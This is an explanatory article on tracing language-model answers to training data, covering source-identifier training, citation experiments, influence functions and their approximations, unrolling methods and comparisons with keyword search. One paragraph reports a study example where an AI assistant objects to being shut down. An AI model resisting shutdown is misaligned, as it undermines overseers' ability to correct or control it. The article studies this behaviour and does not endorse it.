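| Beginning | bro-goo-aus-joh Lora Johnston was born on May 30, 1989. Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams. |
| End | Lora Johnston was born on May 30, 1989. Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams. bro-goo-aus-joh |
| After every sentence | Lora Johnston was born on May 30, 1989. bro-goo-aus-joh Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams. bro-goo-aus-joh |

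The experiment then had three steps:

1. The researchers continued training TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion weights, on all the documents with their identifiers.
2. They trained it on example questions about half of the documents, a stage called instruction tuning. To the question of where Lora Johnston works, the model had to reply "Microsoft Teams" and then "bro-goo-aus-joh".
3. They tested it on 20,000 questions about the other half. The model had trained on these documents and their identifiers, but had never practised citing them.

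In the second step, the loss for a question $z$, an answer $r$ and an identifier $c$ was

$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid z) - \log p_\theta(c \mid r, z)$$

The identifier comes last, so the model practises going from a fact to its source.

For the first step, Khalifa and colleagues changed the usual procedure in one way, by switching off attention between documents. A training sequence usually holds several documents, and attention is the mechanism that lets the model use everything earlier in the sequence. Without the change, the model can connect an identifier with facts from a neighboring document, which severely harmed citation in early tests.

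When the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model could hardly cite the test documents. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that it had learned to connect the identifier with the whole document, whereas a question supplies a single fact. With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8 percent of the test questions correctly. When its answer was correct, its first choice of identifier was also correct 47.3 percent of the time, so it got both right on about 42 percent of the questions. The researchers restricted the model to existing identifiers during the test, so it could cite the wrong document but not invent one.

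Repeating the identifiers increased the training text by about 80 percent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. An alternative that added less text was to put the identifier once, at the end of the document, and train the model to recite the rest of the document between its answer and its citation. This gave reasonable results, but it makes every answer longer.

Citation also required several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. Copying the facts into other documents instead improved the model's answers but not its citations, possibly because the model has to produce the identifier from a fact alone only after the first sentence. After later sentences, it can copy the identifier from earlier in the text. Shuffling the sentences puts different facts first. This would also help explain why documents with more facts were harder to cite, although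 Khalifa and colleagues attribute that to each identifier having to represent more knowledge.

Each fact appeared in only one document, apart from the shuffled copies, which kept the same identifier. This makes scoring simple, because the document where a claim originated is also the only one that supports it and the only one the model could have learned it from. In real text, these can be different documents. If forty quiz sites and a register all date the Tarnbeck footbridge to 1887, a model trained this way might cite any of the forty-one, and the experiment does not show which.

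### Passive and active indexing

Real documents are longer than these, overlap with one another and rarely state a fact in a fixed sentence pattern. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested citation from memory on about 392 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers, and invented documents that the models could not have been trained on before. Each kind of document had its own set of questions.

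The researchers used document titles as identifiers and had a language model write new ones where titles were missing or duplicated. In a preliminary test, a model with 1 billion weights ranked the right identifier first for 53.3 percent of documents when the identifiers were titles, compared with 2.0 percent when they were numbers that encoded the subject.

The simplest method, passive indexing, puts the title at the end of each stretch of text. Active indexing adds exercises written by another language model:

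- Forward exercises go from source to fact. Each question names a document by its title and asks about a person, place or thing in it, and the answer gives the details.
- Backward exercises go from fact to source. The other model receives passages from two to four related documents and writes a question that requires several of them, with an answer that names a title after each claim.

In the main experiments, the exercises totaled 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the original collection. Every model then went through instruction tuning. The table gives citation precision, the percentage of a model's citations that were correct, for two sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5.

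| Weights | Training before instruction tuning | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | None | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 billion | Passive indexing | 17.1 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 3 billion | Forward exercises | 22.6 | 12.8 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 billion | Backward exercises | 24.5 | 19.0 | 17.6 | 7.8 |
| 3 billion | Both | 23.9 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 10.5 |
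| 7 billion | None | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 7 billion | Passive indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 7 billion | Forward exercises | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
| 7 billion | Backward exercises | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| 7 billion | Both | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

The largest gain of active over passive indexing was 30.2 percentage points, which raised the larger model's precision on scientific papers from 2.4 to 32.6 percent. About two in three of its citations were still wrong. On Wikipedia, both models gained only 6.8 points. Results improved further with model size, but a version of Qwen with 14 billion weights reached only 30.8 to 40.9 percent.

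The columns use two different measures. For Wikipedia and web pages, a program judged whether the cited document supported the claim. For scientific papers and invented documents, the citation had to match the one document from which the question came. Huang and colleagues found that 7 percent of the larger model's answers about invented documents cited a different document that also supported the answer. These count as errors under the strict score, although they would serve a reader well.

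Khalifa and colleagues' best method did not transfer to this collection. Putting the title after every fact gave the larger model a precision of 2.5 percent on both scientific papers and invented documents, about the same as with passive indexing. Huang and colleagues attribute the earlier success to the rigid sentences of the synthetic biographies.

Another test on the invented documents helps explain why passive indexing fails. It measured how often a model's first choice of title was right when the model was given either the whole document or only a question and its own answer.

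| Training of the 7-billion-weight model | Given the whole document | Given the question and its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passive indexing | 27.0% | 7.8% |
| Passive indexing, more repetitions | 74.6% | 6.0% |
| Active indexing | 95.2% | 54.2% |

More repetition taught the model to match titles to documents but did not help it cite them. The model could make the match only with the document in front of it, and it doesn't have the document when someone asks a question. The backward exercises train the step it needs to cite a document from memory.

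Huang and colleagues also varied the amount of generated text for the invented documents. Precision was still rising when the exercises reached 16 times the size of the original text. Paraphrases without citation exercises helped less, so the variety of wording accounts for only part of the benefit. It is unclear whether the trend would continue in much larger models and collections. Generating 16 times the original text is easy for a collection of a few million tokens, but it would be enormously expensive for the trillions of tokens used to train a large commercial model. Khalifa and colleagues suggest applying identifiers only to sources that developers already consider reliable, such as Wikipedia.

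The exercises can also attach a real source to a false claim. In one published example, the generated answer cites the Wikipedia article on the film director Jack Arnold for the claim that the television series *Alias Smith and Jones* aired in the 1950s. The series ran from 1971 to 1973. A model that learned this exercise perfectly would repeat the error and cite a real article for it.

### Other ways of preparing for citation

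Researchers can also leave the citing to a separate program. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) continued training nine open models on invented encyclopedia articles and collected the models' answers to questions. A ranking program compared each answer with the articles to find the one that supported it. The researchers trained this program partly on "anti-documents", which resemble the right article but don't support the answer. The right article was among the program's top ten choices 52.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 37.3 percent for the best ordinary search method.

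This program works even if the model has stored no identifiers, but it needs access to the training documents. It also only finds a document that supports the answer. The researchers could be fairly sure that this document was the source because they had put it into the training data, but in an ordinary training collection, the top result might be a page that had no effect on the model.

The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes another approach, in which the owner of a text hides a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in it before training. If the pattern later appears in a model's output, the owner has evidence that the model trained on the text. Like identifiers, watermarks don't help with a model already trained without them.

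### Telling a stored link from a good guess

A model can often cite correctly without having stored where it learned a fact. If someone asks about the population of Copenhagen, a very good guess is that the Wikipedia article titled "Copenhagen" has the answer. In a preliminary experiment by Huang and colleagues, a Llama model with 1 billion weights and no indexing cited the right Wikipedia article for 59.6 percent of trivia questions but answered only 34.7 percent correctly, so it often cited the right article for a question it couldn't answer.

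Such a guess can still lead a reader to the right source, but it only predicts where support is likely to be, and it fails when the topic is misleading. For example, a model with active indexing was asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to communications technology, and it cited a document called "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure". The title fits the topic, but the document did not support the answer. The correct document had a title about Boston's infrastructure initiatives.

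To find out how much their models relied on titles, Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles by how similar in meaning they were to each question about the invented documents, combined with its answer. In over 90 percent of cases, at least one wrong title was more similar than the right one, so picking the most similar title would rarely work. They divided the questions into four groups by the rank of the right title. Precision was 55.9 percent in the easiest group and 40.0 percent in the hardest, where the right title ranked 761st on average. The model evidently used the titles as hints, but most of its success did not depend on them. However, a separate program calculated the similarity scores, and the model may have picked up hints that the program missed.

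Khalifa and colleagues ran a cleaner test by replacing the surname fragments with random eight-digit numbers. The model's first citation was still right for 39.8 percent of its correct answers, down from 47.3 percent with the fragments. The model could not have inferred a number such as 53476421 from Lora Johnston's employer, and the researchers had assigned facts to documents at random, so it must have stored some link between the text and the number.

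The model may have linked each document's identifier to a person rather than to a claim. Each invented person had six facts, and the sample document contains two facts about each of its four people. If that is typical, each person's facts were spread over about three documents. A model that had linked Lora Johnston's name to three identifiers and picked one at random would be right about a third of the time. Khalifa and colleagues checked whether the model was just using surnames, and found that its top ten identifiers for two people with the same surname hardly overlapped. But they did not report the same comparison for two facts about one person, which would show whether the model had linked each fact to its own document.

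Moving a fact between documents would separate a stored link from a guess more decisively. Suppose two county registers describe bridges in the same valley in the same style. Researchers train one model with the date of the Tarnbeck footbridge in the first register, and another with the date in the second. If the models have stored the link, each will cite the register that contained the date in its training data. If they are guessing from the topic, both will cite the same register. The researchers could also ask about a bridge that neither register mentions, to see whether the model cites one of them anyway. Moving the fact resembles the test that Abbas and colleagues used on retrieved pages, but it requires a second training run because the evidence is in the weights.

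### From a correct citation to a credible claim

Even if a model passes all of these tests, its citation would only identify the document that contains the claim, without indicating how reliable that document is. Source-aware training rewards the model equally for writing "1878" followed by the forum's identifier and "1887" followed by the register's. Neither Khalifa and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested whether models cite false claims differently from true ones, and nothing in the training gives a reason to expect that they would.

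A citation does help a reader who already knows the source's track record. In the footbridge example, a reader should be 98 percent sure of a date from the register, but only 74 percent sure without knowing whether it came from the register or the forum. Now the model cites the register. If its citations are right with probability $q$, and a wrong citation reveals nothing about the true source, the reader's confidence should be

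$$P(\text{true}) = 0.98\,q + 0.74\,(1 - q)$$

If a model's citations are right 24 percent of the time, as in the larger Qwen model's answers about invented documents, the reader should be 80 percent sure. If they are right 47 percent of the time, the rate in the synthetic biographies, the reader should be 85 percent sure. The reader could be 98 percent sure only if the citations were always right. The 98 percent figure has to come from somewhere else, such as a comparison of the register with the original surveys.

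The formula also assumes that the model repeats its source accurately. Huang and colleagues examined answers about invented documents and found that in 6.2 percent of them, the model cited the right document but gave the wrong answer. A reader could catch the mistake by opening the document, but one who trusted the answer because the register had a good record would wrongly believe that the register contained the date in the answer.

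## Influence functions: estimating which documents changed an answer

A model that cites the register for "1887" may still have learned the date from a quiz site. To find out whether the register caused the answer, a developer could train the model again without that page and ask the same question. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. Let $\theta$ be the weights after ordinary training, $\theta_{-z}$ the weights after training without document $z$, and $f$ any measurement of the model. The document's leave-one-out effect is

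$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$$

Usually $f$ is the loss on one answer. A positive effect then means the answer becomes less probable without the document, so the document helped to produce it. A forum post that gives 1878 would probably have a negative effect on the loss for "1887".

Retraining a large model once for each of its billions of training documents is impractical. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate each document's effect on an answer from a single trained model.

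### Deriving the estimate

Instead of deleting the document, imagine counting it slightly less. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over $n$ documents. If document $z$ loses a small amount $\varepsilon$ of its weight, the best weights become

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) - \varepsilon L(z, \theta)\right]$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training, and at $\varepsilon = 1/n$ the document drops out of the sum. The estimate measures how fast the best weights start to move as $\varepsilon$ rises from zero and assumes they keep moving at that rate until $\varepsilon = 1/n$.

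The calculation needs two quantities, the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient of a loss, $\nabla L$, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The Hessian, $H$, is a table with one number for each pair of weights that gives how fast the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. It describes how strongly training on all the data would move the weights back if they were shifted away from the best fit.

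At the best fit, the pulls of all the documents cancel, so the average gradient is zero. Weakening one document by $\varepsilon$ leaves an imbalance of $\varepsilon\nabla L(z, \theta)$. The weights then move by some amount $\Delta\theta$ until the pull from the rest of the data restores the balance, which happens when $H\,\Delta\theta \approx \varepsilon\nabla L(z, \theta)$. Solving for $\Delta\theta$, setting $\varepsilon = 1/n$ and multiplying by the gradient of $f$ gives

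$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

From left to right, the product contains the gradient for the query (the question and its answer), the inverse of the Hessian, and the gradient for the training document. Without the factor $1/n$, the product is the document's influence score. A positive score means the document made the answer more probable. Some papers use the opposite sign because the formula that made the method popular gives the effect of adding weight to a document (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026, *Under the Influence*).

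### An example with three numbers

Suppose the training data consists of the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the model is a single number chosen to minimise the average squared error. The best choice is the mean, 5. Let $f$ be the fitted number itself, so its gradient is 1. The squared error on the 9 is $(\theta - 9)^2$, whose gradient at 5 is $2(5 - 9) = -8$. The Hessian of the average squared error is 2. The estimated effect of removing the 9 is therefore

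$$\frac{1}{3} \times 1 \times \frac{1}{2} \times (-8) \approx -1.33$$

The mean of 2 and 4 is 3, so the true change is $-2$.

| Number removed | New fit | True change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| 4 | 5.5 | +0.5 | +0.33 |
| 9 | 3 | −2 | −1.33 |

The estimates rank the three numbers correctly, but each is only two-thirds of the true change because the formula uses the Hessian of the full data. Removing the 9 also removes a third of the pull that holds the fit in place, so the fit moves further than the formula predicts.

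With $n$ numbers, removing one 9 changes the fit by $(5 - 9)/(n - 1)$, and the estimate is $(5 - 9)/n$. If the data contained a hundred copies of each number, the true change would be $-0.01338$ and the estimate would be $-0.01333$. This source of error hardly matters for one page among billions.

The calculation uses only the numbers, so the 9 gets the same score whether it is a surveyor's careful measurement and the 2 and 4 are guesses, or it is a typing error. It has the most influence because it is furthest from the others.

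### Influence and error in early experiments

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique into modern machine learning. They showed that training examples on which a simple classifier has a high loss tend to have more influence, and they used this to find mistakes. They reversed the "spam" or "not spam" label on a random tenth of 4,147 training emails, then simulated a person checking the emails in order of their influence on the model. This repaired the data with less checking than a random order or one that started with the highest loss. A high influence score can therefore be a sign that an example is wrong.

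Accurate records can also cause errors. Koh and Liang trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. Only 3 of the 24 children in the data had been readmitted, but the researchers deleted 20 who had not, leaving 3 readmitted children out of 4. The model then misjudged many children. For one of them, each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The mistake could therefore be traced to those four records, although none was false. To understand why they were misleading, someone would still need to know how the researchers had selected them.

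Koh and Liang also compared the estimates with actual retraining on images of handwritten digits. The match was close for a simple classifier. For a small neural network that had not finished training, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. But they retrained the network from its existing weights rather than from scratch, which keeps the new model close to the old one and makes the test easier.

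### Making the calculation affordable

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, which is far too large to store or invert. Each document's gradient also contains 8 billion numbers. Researchers can reduce the computation without losing accuracy by multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse Hessian once, then comparing the result with every document's gradient. They still have to approximate the Hessian, and the main methods differ in how much of it they keep.

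The method that needs the least compute leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly. This gradient similarity measures whether a small training step on the document would also make the answer more probable, but it ignores the effect of the rest of the training data. Koh and Liang showed the resulting error with a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training images of 7s looked so unlike a test image of a 7 that they made the model less sure of it. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise the test image, and every 1 appeared to hurt.

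Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, further reduced the computation needed for gradient similarity by training a small text model to predict it. Their program scored documents about 35 times faster than a method that computes gradients on the 4-billion-weight target model. It became much less accurate on kinds of text that were missing from its own training data.

A more faithful method, K-FAC, keeps part of the Hessian by making two simplifications:

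- It ignores interactions between different layers of the network, so each layer has its own smaller table.
- Within a layer, it treats the inputs as independent of the error signals that training sends back. Each table then becomes a product of two far smaller ones.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, K-FAC replaces a table of a trillion entries with two of a million each. But it can't represent that certain inputs tend to occur together with large errors. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps the directions K-FAC finds and remeasures the curvature along each one, using actual gradients from the model.

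Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) found in *Better Hessians Matter* that a better Hessian consistently gave better scores on small networks that classify handwritten digits. This had not been obvious, because the formula itself is only approximate for neural networks. Most of the error came from the curvature values that EK-FAC corrects. Sindlinger and colleagues, who worked with language models and compressed gradients, saw no clear benefit from the same correction and used plain K-FAC. The compression may have discarded some of the detail that the correction improves.

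EK-FAC made influence functions usable on large language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), mostly at Anthropic, analysed models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest model previously analysed this way had 300 million. They covered only one type of layer and a fraction of the training text, so they probably missed some of the most influential passages.

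In one example, an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages only shared words with this reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. The larger model apparently drew on text with a similar theme, although the influence was spread over many passages.

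Grosse and colleagues also found that a passage's influence fell almost to zero when the words related to the answer came before the words related to the question. A page stating that "in 1887 the town opened the Tarnbeck footbridge" might therefore have little influence on a model's answer when it is asked when the footbridge opened, although the page contains the date. This matches the reversal curse, which also limited what models learned in the experiments with source tags.

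Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, were able to search an entire training collection. It had 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, and they had used it to train a model with 8 billion weights. Their method, TrackStar, processes each passage's gradient in four steps:

1. It divides every entry by that entry's typical size, so that a few unusually active weights do not dominate.
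2. It compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers, each a random mixture of the original entries.
3. It applies an approximate Hessian to the compressed version. This also plays down features that many of the questions share, such as their standard wording.
4. It rescales the result to a length of one.

The program can store these short lists and reuse them for every later question. Rescaling stops passages with very large gradients from appearing near the top of every ranking. It also discards the size of the effect, so a TrackStar score can rank passages but can't estimate how much removing one would change an answer.

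Retraining would have taken too much compute, so the researchers tested TrackStar by giving the finished model one more training step on a passage that TrackStar ranked highly and measuring how much the probability of the answer rose. This test measures the effect of training on the passage once more at the end, which may differ from the effect of never having trained on it.

### Assumptions that neural networks break

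The derivation requires three conditions that large language models don't meet. Training must have reached the lowest possible loss, the loss must curve upwards in every direction around that point, and that point must be the only lowest one, so that retraining without a document leads to a slightly shifted version of the same model.

Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save money or to avoid fitting the data too closely. The documents' gradients then don't cancel out, so some of the change after further training would have happened with or without the document in question.

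The Hessian often has no usable inverse either. Suppose the model for 2, 4 and 9 had two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its output was their sum. It could reach 5 with 2 and 3, or with 1 and 4, and both pairs would fit the data equally well. The loss doesn't change when one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the formula requires a division by zero. Neural networks have many such flat directions, and others in which the loss curves downwards. Researchers therefore replace $H$ with a simpler matrix $G$ that has no negative curvature, and add a small constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction.

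Chance is also a problem, because training starts from random weights and takes the documents in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If a developer retrains without the register and the answer changes, the change may be due to the random seed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) lists several recent studies of language models in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

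One reply is that the scores are accurate answers to a different question. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between the estimate and retraining into five parts. Three were responsible for most of it:

- Retraining starts from random weights, whereas the estimate describes a small move from the existing ones.
- Damping penalises large changes in the weights.
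- The original model had not finished training.

The errors from treating a curve as a straight line and from solving the equations approximately were usually at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that the estimate closely matches another quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. With finished weights $\theta_s$, it is

$$\arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta_s) - \varepsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_s\rVert^2\right]$$

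The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. The second rewards a higher loss on document $z$, and the third keeps the weights near their current values. Together they make a trained model worse at predicting $z$ while changing as little else as possible.

This is reasonable to measure, and Bae and colleagues argue that it is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples. But it doesn't justify saying that a model would not have answered "1887" if it had been retrained without the register. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against this substitute and acknowledged that they had not examined how well it captures the training effects they are interested in.

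### Following a document through the whole training run

A different approach drops the assumption that training has finished. Unrolling methods calculate how a small change in a document's weight would have altered every later step. For simple gradient descent, let $r_t$ be the resulting change in the model's weights at step $t$, per unit of weight taken from the document. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the rule as

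$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, r_t + \frac{\eta}{B}\nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the Hessian for the batch at step $t$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the last term applies only when the batch includes the document. Each appearance of the document adds to the difference between the two hypothetical runs, and later batches change the effect of earlier appearances. The rule therefore accounts for when the model saw the document. The ordinary influence formula can't do this, as *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) points out, because it uses only the finished weights.

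In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the same kind of derivative exactly by working backwards from the answer to the first training step. Their program saves some of the intermediate models and recomputes the others as needed. To test the method, they fine-tuned Gemma, an open model with 2 billion weights, then repeated the training with a random 1 percent of the examples missing and everything else the same, including the random seed. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97. Two older methods, EK-FAC and TRAK (which compresses gradients at random, much as TrackStar does), did no better than guessing.

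This is by far the closest match with retraining of any method here, but the older methods were at a disadvantage because they can at best predict an average over random seeds. The test also measured the combined effect of removing many examples, not the effect of removing a single page. MAGIC became less accurate when the researchers removed as much as 20 percent of the data, because it calculates the initial rate of change exactly but assumes that the rate stays constant. In the example with three numbers, if training continues long enough, the rule for $r_t$ settles at $-1.33$ for the 9, the same as the influence formula, instead of the true $-2$.

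The main obstacle is the amount of computation. MAGIC needs three to five times as much as the training run itself, and it has to repeat this for every question. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of repetitions by running mixtures of questions through the calculation and estimating the individual scores from the results. The largest language model in the paper had 92 million weights.

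MAGIC also needs small changes to the training data to have small, predictable effects, which isn't the case with many standard training procedures. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the documents used in those steps.

### One model or many possible models

Fixing the random seed makes sense for someone who wants to know why a particular chatbot gave a particular answer. But a developer deciding whether to keep a source in the next training set needs to know how that source affects the model across many possible training runs.

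Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat training as a random draw from a distribution of models. They define a document's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without that document in the training data. Comparing only the averages of these distributions can miss an influence. Suppose that every run with the register page gives "1887" a probability of 60 percent, while without the page, half the runs give it 90 percent and half give it 30 percent. The average is 60 percent in both cases, so a score based on averages would be zero, even though removing the page makes the model's answer depend on the training run. In a small curve-fitting experiment, the researchers found that removing one data point barely moved the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

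They also proved, under certain assumptions, that the influence formula approximates what unrolling would give after very long training, even when the loss has many low points. This helps explain why the formula sometimes works on neural networks even though its original derivation doesn't apply to them. The result gives less support for using the formula on language models, because their developers tend to stop training early.

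### Why a well-learned fact can leave a weak trace

Research up to 2026 concentrated on making the Hessian approximation better or faster. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found larger gains in less-studied parts of the calculation. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5, an open model with 4 billion weights, on invented facts, so that only their documents could have taught it the answers. One set of facts covered made-up functions that always return the same value, and the other covered made-up rules for sorting objects into queues.

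The researchers varied the number of documents per fact, $N$, and measured the share of the right documents that ranked in the top $N$. With 50 functions, as $N$ rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. Keyword search did well throughout because the functions and rules had distinctive names.

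Some of this decline may be justified. When 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them might change very little. But Yu and colleagues also found two flaws in the scores.

The evidence for a fact usually lies in a few tokens, while the standard score averages over the whole document. In a long page about the history of Tarnbeck, the token "1887" would count for very little. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a training token the probability $p$, the gradient of the ordinary loss is

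$$\nabla\left[-\log p\right] = (1 - p)\,\nabla\left[-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

The factor $1 - p$ shrinks as the model becomes more confident, so the register's sentence appears less influential as the model learns it better. Once the model predicts "1887" in that sentence with 99 percent probability, the factor is one hundredth.

To fix this, the researchers used the negative log-odds (the expression in the right-hand brackets) as the loss when computing gradients, and averaged the scores of only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. The table shows the share of correct documents that plain gradient similarity found in one setting, where each fact had 50 documents and the irrelevant documents had the same format as the questions.

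| Loss used for the gradients | Average over all tokens | Average over the top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across six methods, the two changes together raised the average share by between 35 and 72 percentage points.

The documents that state a fact may not be the ones that changed the model, so Yu and colleagues also ran a retraining test on an existing benchmark of real facts. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased the drop from 8 to 40 percent for TRAK. Both changes together increased it from 30 to 46 percent for EK-FAC, the largest drop of any method. Selecting the top tokens made little difference here, so its benefit probably depends on how the documents are written.

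The retraining result is good evidence that the new scores identify causes better, at least for fine-tuned models and one-token answers. However, the scores no longer estimate the leave-one-out effect, because they use gradients of a loss the model was never trained on.

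## Whether influential documents support the claim

Even if an influence method correctly identified the ten documents that did most to produce an answer, a reader might not find the answer in any of them.

Influence depends on a particular model, whereas support depends only on what the document states or implies.

A document can influence a model's answer without supporting it. For example, a quiz page might list fifty capital cities, including Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, without naming their countries. Training on the list makes a model more likely to write "Ouagadougou" wherever a sentence calls for a capital city. This raises the odds of a right answer about Burkina Faso, but nobody could use the list to check that answer.

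A document can also support a claim while having almost no influence on the model's answer. For example, an encyclopedia page may state the fact outright but come up late in training, when the model already gives "Ouagadougou" a probability of 99.9 percent. The model's loss on that word is about 0.001, so training on it barely changes the model. Removing the page would hardly change the answer, even though it is the page a careful reader would want to see.

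### Early tests against keyword search

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, called the search for the training examples that taught a model a fact "fact tracing". To test a method, they needed to know the right examples in advance, so they picked facts that a trained model didn't know, trained it further on sentences stating them, and counted those sentences as the correct answers. One set of sentences came from Wikipedia and stated real facts. Another stated invented facts about things with names such as "entity-4", which other sentences called "IV-entity", so that methods couldn't rely on matching words alone.

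Some cases of support were borderline. A model can learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that states it, or infer it from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu. The labels for the real facts mostly covered sentences that stated the fact directly. The researchers chose the invented facts at random, so that no fact implied another.

They compared attribution methods with BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results. For a query $q$ and a document $d$, it adds up a score for each word $w$ that they share:

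$$\text{BM25}(q, d) = \sum_{w \in q} \text{rarity}(w) \cdot \frac{(k+1)\, n_w}{n_w + k\left(1 - b + b\,\ell/\bar{\ell}\right)}$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $\ell$ is the document's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length, and $k$ and $b$ are constants that the user sets. Rare words count for more, so "Tarnbeck" adds far more to the score than "opened". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a long document scores lower than a short one with the same matches.

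BM25 doesn't use the model, so it ranks the documents the same way for every model, even one that never trained on them. On real facts, it still found the right sentences better than every attribution method Akyürek and colleagues tried.

This may be partly because the model already half-knew many of the real facts. The new sentences would then have taught it little, so a method that measures influence should give them little weight. The researchers called this saturation. The Wikipedia sentences also shared many words with the questions, which favors BM25. The attribution methods were much more competitive on the invented facts, especially when the wording varied.

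*FASTTRACK* (2024) points out that BM25 ranks a text highly if it shares words with the query, even if the two contradict each other. A page stating that the Tarnbeck footbridge "opened in 1878, not 1887" would score well as support for the claim that it opened in 1887. BM25 also did much worse when the researchers paraphrased the queries.

### A search through a full training collection

The early tests were easier than a real search because each method had to pick the right sentences out of only a few hundred candidates. In Chang and colleagues' TrackStar study, the older method TRAK scored 0.401 out of 1 on a ranking measure with 300 wrong candidates per question, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

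Their main experiment searched all of C4, the collection they had trained their model on. They used 5,415 facts, in prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". To measure support, they had another model judge whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages stated or implied the fact. To measure influence, they used the test from the previous section, which checks how much the right answer's probability rises after one more training step on each passage.

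| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko, which compares texts by meaning | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |
| TrackStar without the Hessian | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar without the Hessian or rescaling | 1.5% | 0.04 points |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than two and a half times as much effect on the model. The judging model was wrong about roughly one passage in eight, too few to explain a gap this large.

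The search through Wikipedia sentences showed the same split. Sentences already labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points on average, and the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90 points, although many of them did not state the fact.

TrackStar had some advantage in the influence test, since its scores and the test both depend on the finished model's gradients. The experiment shows that stating a fact and having an effect on the finished model are different properties. Because of saturation, it doesn't show that BM25's passages taught the model less during training.

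Some of TrackStar's highest-ranked passages show how a text can help without stating the answer.

| Prompt | Model's answer | Passage that TrackStar ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of | Addis Ababa | A biography of a professor in California named Alemayehu Mariam |
| Munich Symphony Orchestra originated in the following country | Germany | Details of a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra |
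| Cadillac was formed in the city of | Detroit | Notes for a podcast about 1990s nostalgia |
| Ricky Gervais works as | Actor | A fan's blog post that calls him an actor, director and writer |

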